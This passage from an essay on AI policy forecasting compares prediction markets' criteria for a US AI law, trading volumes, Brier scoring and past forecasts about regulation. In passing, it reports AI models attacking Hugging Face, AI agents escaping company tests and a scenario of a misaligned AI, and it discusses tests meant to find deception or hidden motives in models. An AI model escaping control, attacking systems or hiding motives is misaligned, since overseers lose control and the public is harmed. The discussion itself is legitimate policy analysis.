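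The revision makes political will less valuable, though still very valuable. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowered the total risk by 0.38 points on the original estimates and lowers it by 0.26 on the revised ones. Technical research can achieve a similar reduction. Greenblatt originally thought Plan D 45% likely, so research that cut the risk under that plan from 45% to 43% would lower the total by 0.9 points. To achieve the same reduction, advocates would have to move about 3.5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, up from 2.4 on the original estimates.

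Nobody knows whether the next $10 million would buy more political will or more research, and the risk estimates are one forecaster's judgement. They suggest that research would still be needed if there were more political will, since even close cooperation between governments leaves a risk of almost one in five. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for.

The value of advocacy also depends on whether political will would rise without it. By mid-2026 about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023 but still only about 7% of Congress. Todd expects political will to increase as AI becomes more powerful and probably more unpopular, and thinks an event such as an escaped AI could push governments to act. He therefore wants people to work out now how an international slowdown would operate and how countries could check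 each other's compliance. Ord's argument supports this kind of early work, because governments that suddenly want a slowdown may not have years to develop inspections.

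## How these forecasts are tested, and how they have fared

Todd's prediction that political will would grow as AI became more powerful has no date or number, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Forecasts on prediction markets have to be more definite. Each market has a deadline and *resolution criteria*, the written rules that decide whether the answer was yes or no. Traders who get it wrong lose money.

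### What counts as an AI law

Two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, let people bet on whether the United States will enact an AI law by the end of 2026. A "yes" contract pays $1 if that happens and nothing if it doesn't. Paying 30 cents for the contract is a fair bet for someone who thinks the chance is 30%, so people usually read the price as a probability.

The two exchanges define an AI law differently. Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* counts a law that forbids the creation of products that use large language models, limits how developers train them, bans them from certain uses such as dealing with customers, or restricts trade in them with other countries. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* has roughly the same first three conditions, but it leaves out trade and includes laws that require human oversight of AI systems.

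Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use money, asks a different question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. A presidential order would be enough for a yes. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a play-money market that copies Metaculus's result, summarises the criteria. The government has to impose a new requirement, such as safety tests or incident reports, on private AI developers or deployers to prevent material harm. The requirement must apply to models because of their general abilities, not because of a particular use or audience.

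The table shows how these rules would apply to three of the bills described earlier and two invented laws. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not rulings by the platforms.

| If this became law in 2026 | Kalshi | Polymarket | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish safety frameworks (FRONTIER Act) | No | No | Probably yes |
| Powerful AI must have an off switch (Lieu–Moran bill) | No | Probably yes | Probably yes |
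| Nobody may build superintelligence (Sanders–Casar bill) | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbots may not act as companions for children | Yes | Yes | No |
| American chatbots may not be sold to one named country | Yes | Probably no | Probably no |

Congress could therefore pass its first law on leading AI companies' safety plans, and both real-money prediction markets could still resolve to no. Kalshi's market could also resolve to yes because of a trade restriction unrelated to fear of extreme harm.

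This problem has already come up with the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* mentions the act in its note on the 2025 contract, which was still trading at 1 cent in December. The exchange evidently didn't count the act, although many people would call it an AI law.

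Traders also have to consider who interprets the rules. Kalshi's staff decide, using the Library of Congress's records. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote if the answer is disputed.

### Prices and trading volumes

Kalshi's price fell in the first half of 2026. It was 32 cents in mid-March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and 17 cents on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. About half of this fall could have come from the passage of time alone. If a law is equally likely to pass on any day, someone who put the chance at 32% with 292 days left, and then learned nothing new, should have put it at

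$$1 - (1 - 0.32)^{212/292} \approx 0.24$$

with 212 days left.

Polymarket's price fell faster, from 30 cents on 18 May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, to 9 cents on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. The estimated chance of a federal AI law therefore fell by more than two thirds while the total amount traded rose by only about $1,200, from about $98,200 to about $99,400. At another point, Orrery recorded a seven-point drop in a day alongside a volume of about $150. One or two people changing their minds could have caused moves of this size.

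Kalshi's contract had even less trading. On 3 June ClearMarket counted $31 of trades in the previous day and about $7,100 in total. Kalshi lets one trader hold a position of up to $25,000, more than three times the total traded by then.

In a busy market, the gap between Kalshi's 17 cents and Polymarket's 9 cents would probably have been smaller. A trader could have bought "yes" on Polymarket for 9 cents and "no" on Kalshi for about 83 cents. If both markets resolved the same way, the trader would get back $1 for 92 cents, a return of almost 9% in seven months before fees. But the two markets had different rules, so a ban on selling chatbots to one country could resolve Kalshi's to yes and Polymarket's to no, and the trader would lose everything. The different rules and the small amount of money anyone could have made help explain why nobody had closed the gap.

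Polymarket's 2025 version of the question attracted slightly more money but still few people. Struct counted 499 traders and 2,432 transactions worth about $110,000 in total, an average of $45 per transaction. Markets can be accurate when many informed people compete to correct mistakes, but traders in this market had little to gain from doing so.

Metaculus's forecast was 21% on 26 July, five days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Since the question opened, 820 people had contributed to the forecast, far more than had bet on the 2025 market. The page listed "Watered down EO" as a reason for a lower forecast, probably referring to Trump's June executive order, which is voluntary for companies.

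An apparently automated trader on Manifold had bet on a stricter order. It switched from no to yes in May because the White House was studying a plan to vet AI models before release and Google's Gemini model estimated the chance at 45%. A compulsory vetting order would have met the market's criteria. The trader also cited the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks, but the criteria exclude rules aimed at a particular audience.

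The summer's incidents led to bills but no quick vote. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Senate had three AI bills and no timetable for voting on any of them. None had become law by early December. On the same assumption of a constant daily chance, Kalshi's 17% in June would have fallen to about 2% by 5 December. The true chance could be higher, because a lame-duck Congress can pass many laws in its last weeks.

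These markets close on 31 December, too soon to test the boldest forecast made after the election. Hashim expects a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027, so a "no" would be consistent with his forecast.

### Working out a Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

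RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* gives a finished example. It asked a crowd of forecasters whether the United States would enact a law before 2026 that created binding requirements aimed specifically at AI. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws didn't count. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and no such law passed, so the forecast scored

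$$(0.01 - 0)^2 = 0.0001.$$

A forecaster's record in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* implies that the crowd's forecast was about 4% on 1 May 2025. That forecast scored 0.0016, which is 16 times worse than the later one but still excellent.

The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

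which is lowest when $q = p$. But the formula also shows how little one result can prove. If the true chance was 4%, saying 1% would worsen the expected score by only 0.0009. To tell the two forecasts apart with reasonable confidence, one would need the results of roughly 700 similar questions, and Congress produces only about one a year.

Other forecasters did well on similar questions about 2025. Late in the year, Quiver Quantitative recorded a 6% chance on Kalshi's version of the question. These scores show that forecasters knew Congress was slow. They are weak evidence about whether society will respond to AI in time, because optimists and pessimists could both have predicted that no such law would pass in 2025.

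Longer-range questions bear more directly on that dispute. Metaculus asks whether the United States will adopt a law, regulation or order requiring safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. In August 2025 the forecast was 35%. A second Metaculus question, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), asked whether the forecast would be above 35% on that date, and it was not. By November the forecast was down to 25%, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025). The shorter time remaining would have lowered it only to about 33%, so most of the fall came from forecasters changing their minds.

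The odds also depend heavily on the kind of law. In October 2025 Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 43% chance of restrictions on deepfakes of real people before January 2027, 23% for more liability for harm caused by AI, and 13% for restrictions on models above a certain size. Traders thought Congress much more likely to deal with a familiar harm than with powerful AI itself. Few people were trading, but the ranking is plausible.

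Most of these questions cover only whether a law will pass, and not whether it will stay in force. Under the rules of Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a safety law that took effect and was repealed soon afterwards would still count. This is a serious omission, given how quickly Biden's order ended.

### How the dated forecasts have fared

Few well-known forecasts about the response to AI came with criteria as clear as RAND's. The table shows how each forecast had fared by early December 2026.

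| Forecast | Made by | Year | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreed sign that AGI is near will appear before AGI itself | Yudkowsky | 2017 | Open |
| Any general panic about AI will start by coincidence and focus on trivial dangers | Yudkowsky | 2017 | Too vague |
| Policy elites will have a risk awareness moment by 2026 (60%) | Bristol AI Safety Centre | 2023 | Too vague |
| Rules will tighten as AI grows more capable | Matthew Barnett | 2023 | Wrong so far for US federal rules |
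| The US will adopt sensible rules on detecting AI deception before 2035 (60–90%) | Matthew Barnett | 2023 | Open |
| The US government will have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Open |
| A leak about a misaligned AI will lead to subpoenas and an oversight committee in October 2027 | "AI 2027" | 2025 | Open |
| The US will not enact an AI law before 2026 (99%) | RAND's crowd | 2025 | Right |

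Yudkowsky's claim about fire alarms has held up so far. After AI agents escaped from company tests, senators, executives and researchers still disagreed about how close AGI was. But the claim concerns the whole period before AGI, so nobody can score it until AGI arrives, and people may not agree on when that is. His critics could also be right even if the claim is true, because governments set up safety institutes in 2023 without agreeing that AGI was near.

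His prediction about panic is harder to judge. Concern in the United States jumped after ChatGPT's release, which was a real advance in AI and not a coincidence. But many officials worried more about misinformation, which he might call a relatively trivial danger, than about extinction. It also isn't clear that anything so far amounts to a general panic.

The Bristol AI Safety Centre gave a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026, but did not clearly define what would count as one. The bill to ban superintelligence and the calls for urgent action by dozens of members of Congress in September could count as evidence that it has happened, but the bill has little chance of passing and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. The forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 if the answer is yes and 0.36 if it is no, so whether it beats a coin flip's 0.25 depends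 on how the judge reads the definition. "By 2026" could also mean either the start or the end of the year.

Barnett's forecast about deception is the most precise long-range forecast by an optimist. Besides the simulations and "lie detectors" mentioned earlier, he gave other examples of rules that would count as fulfilling it. Regulators might require developers to question a model after altering its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, much as one might question a drunk person. They might also require developers to search its internal workings for hidden motives, or to create many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would reveal what the others were hiding.

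No American rule, including California's SB 53, prescribes such tests yet. Three years without a rule is only weak evidence against Barnett's forecast, because he allowed 11 years. If the chance of a rule were the same every year, someone who put the probability at 60 to 90% in November 2023 should now put it at about 48 to 81%. Barnett expected rules to tighten as AI improved, so he presumably thought a rule was more likely in the later years, and his probability should have fallen less.

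His range also makes the forecast harder to score. If the rules arrive in time, a forecast of 90% would score an excellent 0.01 and one of 60% a mediocre 0.16. If they don't, the scores would be 0.81 and 0.36. He should therefore be judged mainly on whether he was on the right side of 50%.

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that the US government would take up "some form" of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As of December 2026, private companies were still building the leading American models, though that could still change in time for the forecast to come true. People could disagree about what counts as a government project, for example if officials gained the power to approve training runs but companies still carried them out.

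"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells a detailed story, so one wrong scene wouldn't show that its general picture was wrong. In the story, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that a leading company's AI is misaligned, Congress sends subpoenas, and the government joins a committee to oversee the company. In reality, the companies disclosed the failures of 2026 themselves, and the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas about a year earlier than Congress does in the story. The scenario correctly predicted that evidence of misbehaviour would lead to an official inquiry. It is not yet known whether the government will gain control over a company's decisions.

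Forecasts that seem settled can remain in dispute. Twelve years after the 2011 debate, Barnett called Yudkowsky's basement scenario very unlikely, and readers who replied could not agree on what Yudkowsky had predicted. One said that a takeoff lasting months was still the most likely kind, followed by one lasting weeks, and counted this as a mild win for Yudkowsky. Another found that view incomprehensible when single laboratories were worth around $100 billion. A third said the basement was never the point, and that Yudkowsky had been arguing about how few insights AGI would need.

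### Who deserves the credit?

Barnett presented the events of 2023 as evidence that society responds to AI risk by itself, but several readers drew almost the opposite conclusion. One wrote that the new policies did not "just happen" and that people in the AI safety community had worked hard on them. Another thought most of that year's successes would not have happened without those people. On this view, worried people were right to doubt that society would respond unprompted, and were now getting results because they had acted on that doubt.

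Barnett's main evidence was that the burst of activity followed impressive advances in language models, not a new campaign by effective altruists. Another reader suggested checking places where fear of extinction had less influence. China and the European Union had started regulating AI before that fear was widespread, which supports Barnett. But the reader thought key parts of Biden's order owed a lot to people worried about catastrophe. Without their influence, the order would probably have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document about harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

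Both sides may be right about what led to Biden's order. He may have needed public alarm over ChatGPT to act, and safety advocates' existing proposals to know what to do. If so, the reporting rules would not exist if either had been missing. The alarm over ChatGPT better explains why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2020, while the advocates' work better explains why some of the rules concerned catastrophe.

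The dispute matters because of the advice Barnett drew from it. The value of a campaign for a law is

$$P(\text{law} \mid \text{campaign}) - P(\text{law} \mid \text{no campaign}).$$

A prediction market estimates the first term, since campaigners are already at work. Nobody observes the second, which is the default response without them. A critic complained that Barnett's forecast covered only what would happen, not what would happen without intervention. Barnett replied that forecasting a world without the campaigners was of little value, because they would almost certainly intervene. That is sensible if the aim is to predict the future. But his advice to campaign less for regulation depends on the second term being nearly as large as the first, and his forecast of 60 to 90% doesn't show that.

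Safety organisations had more money and staff in 2025 than in 2023, yet federal rules on AI became weaker, so advocacy alone doesn't produce regulation. The weakening also counts against the idea that regulation arrives by default. One critic had warned Barnett that the trend towards regulation might stall or reverse without continued work by people worried about AI, but it reversed even though that work continued.

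### When would a response be good enough?

People who agree on what governments will do may still disagree about whether it will be enough. Another of Barnett's readers thought that people disagree about how competent society is mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. This reader wrote that engineers who build dangerous things usually understand how they work and can predict what they will do, but that nobody understands AI systems that well. Few measures short of a complete stop would therefore much reduce the reader's alarm, and the reader found the policies of 2023 encouraging only because they made a stop slightly more likely.

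Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate the same policies much more highly, because if ordinary testing catches most problems, reporting rules and a competent safety institute are a large part of what is needed. Barnett accepted that governments might respond energetically and still barely reduce the risk of extinction, but he saw no strong evidence that alignment was hard enough for that to happen.

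A law can also be well made but address the wrong danger, which someone who only counted laws and institutes would miss. One person at the 2023 Bletchley summit noticed that delegates hardly discussed AI agents, perhaps because agents were then so poor that good ones were hard to imagine. Three years later, agents caused the incidents that brought Congress back to the subject.

### Why they couldn't find a question to bet on

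Forecasters who disagree this much should be able to bet against each other. Barnett asked his critics for concrete predictions, and one of them offered three. One was whether fewer than 10% of Americans would call AI the most important issue in 2028. Another concerned the future opinion of the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Barnett declined. He said he wanted to predict how strict, well designed and broad the rules would be, and that rules could be strict even if few voters cared about AI. He also didn't see what disagreement the third question was supposed to capture.

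The critic thought it would be very hard to define the quality of regulation objectively. Barnett had already created a Manifold market on his deception forecast, and the critic had bet *yes*, agreeing that the rules would probably come. But the market didn't test their disagreement about what the rules would achieve. The critic expected deceptive AI to remain a mostly unsolved problem in 2035.

The critic's predictions also applied only if transformative AI had not arrived by the date in question. Such a condition is hard to avoid, because it is unclear what a bet would mean after AI had transformed the world. But it excludes the case pessimists worry about most, in which AI arrives before the response does. Market prices have a similar limitation. They mostly reflect futures in which people survive to collect, because a trader who expects a catastrophe gains nothing from a bet that pays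 out after it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column about forecasting, raises the possibility that Polymarket and Kalshi have the wrong questions. It lists whether AI will be misaligned among the questions behind important disagreements. A market on that question would need a rule for deciding the answer, and people who disagree about AI risk would probably disagree about the rule too.

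Better bets would cover each stage of the response separately. For example, people could forecast whether a US regulator will have stopped or delayed a model's release by the end of 2028, or whether any law will require developers to test for deception using a method the regulator chose. Court or agency records could resolve both questions. Neither answer would show how hard alignment is, but pessimists would expect fewer of these steps to happen than Barnett would.

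### Forecasts that change the response

A forecast of regulation, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect the outcome by changing whether campaigners, companies and politicians act. If campaigners believe strong laws are coming anyway, some of them will work on other things, and the laws become less likely. If they expect governments to do nothing, they may work harder and prove the forecast wrong.

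A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that a law has a 40% chance of passing with no campaign and an 80% chance with a full one. Suppose also that campaigners reduce their effort in proportion to a published forecast $f$, so that nobody campaigns if the forecast is 100%. The chance of a law is then

$$0.4 + 0.4\,(1 - f).$$

If a respected forecaster publishes 80%, most campaigners leave and the chance falls to 48%. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the chance rises to 64%. Only a forecast of about 57% remains correct after everybody has read it. A forecaster who published 80% and was later criticised for overconfidence could fairly say that the number was right until people acted on it.

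A forecast can also make its own outcome more likely. If AI companies believe Hashim that a strong law is coming in early 2027, they may negotiate over its details instead of opposing it, which would make it easier to pass. A senator who sees a low prediction-market price for a bill may decide it isn't worth the time, which would make it less likely to pass.

These markets hold so little money that a lobbyist or campaigner could probably move a price for less than a newspaper advertisement costs. There is no sign that anyone has tried. But a politician or journalist who quotes one of these prices may be repeating the opinion of a few people, some of whom may want the forecast to come true.
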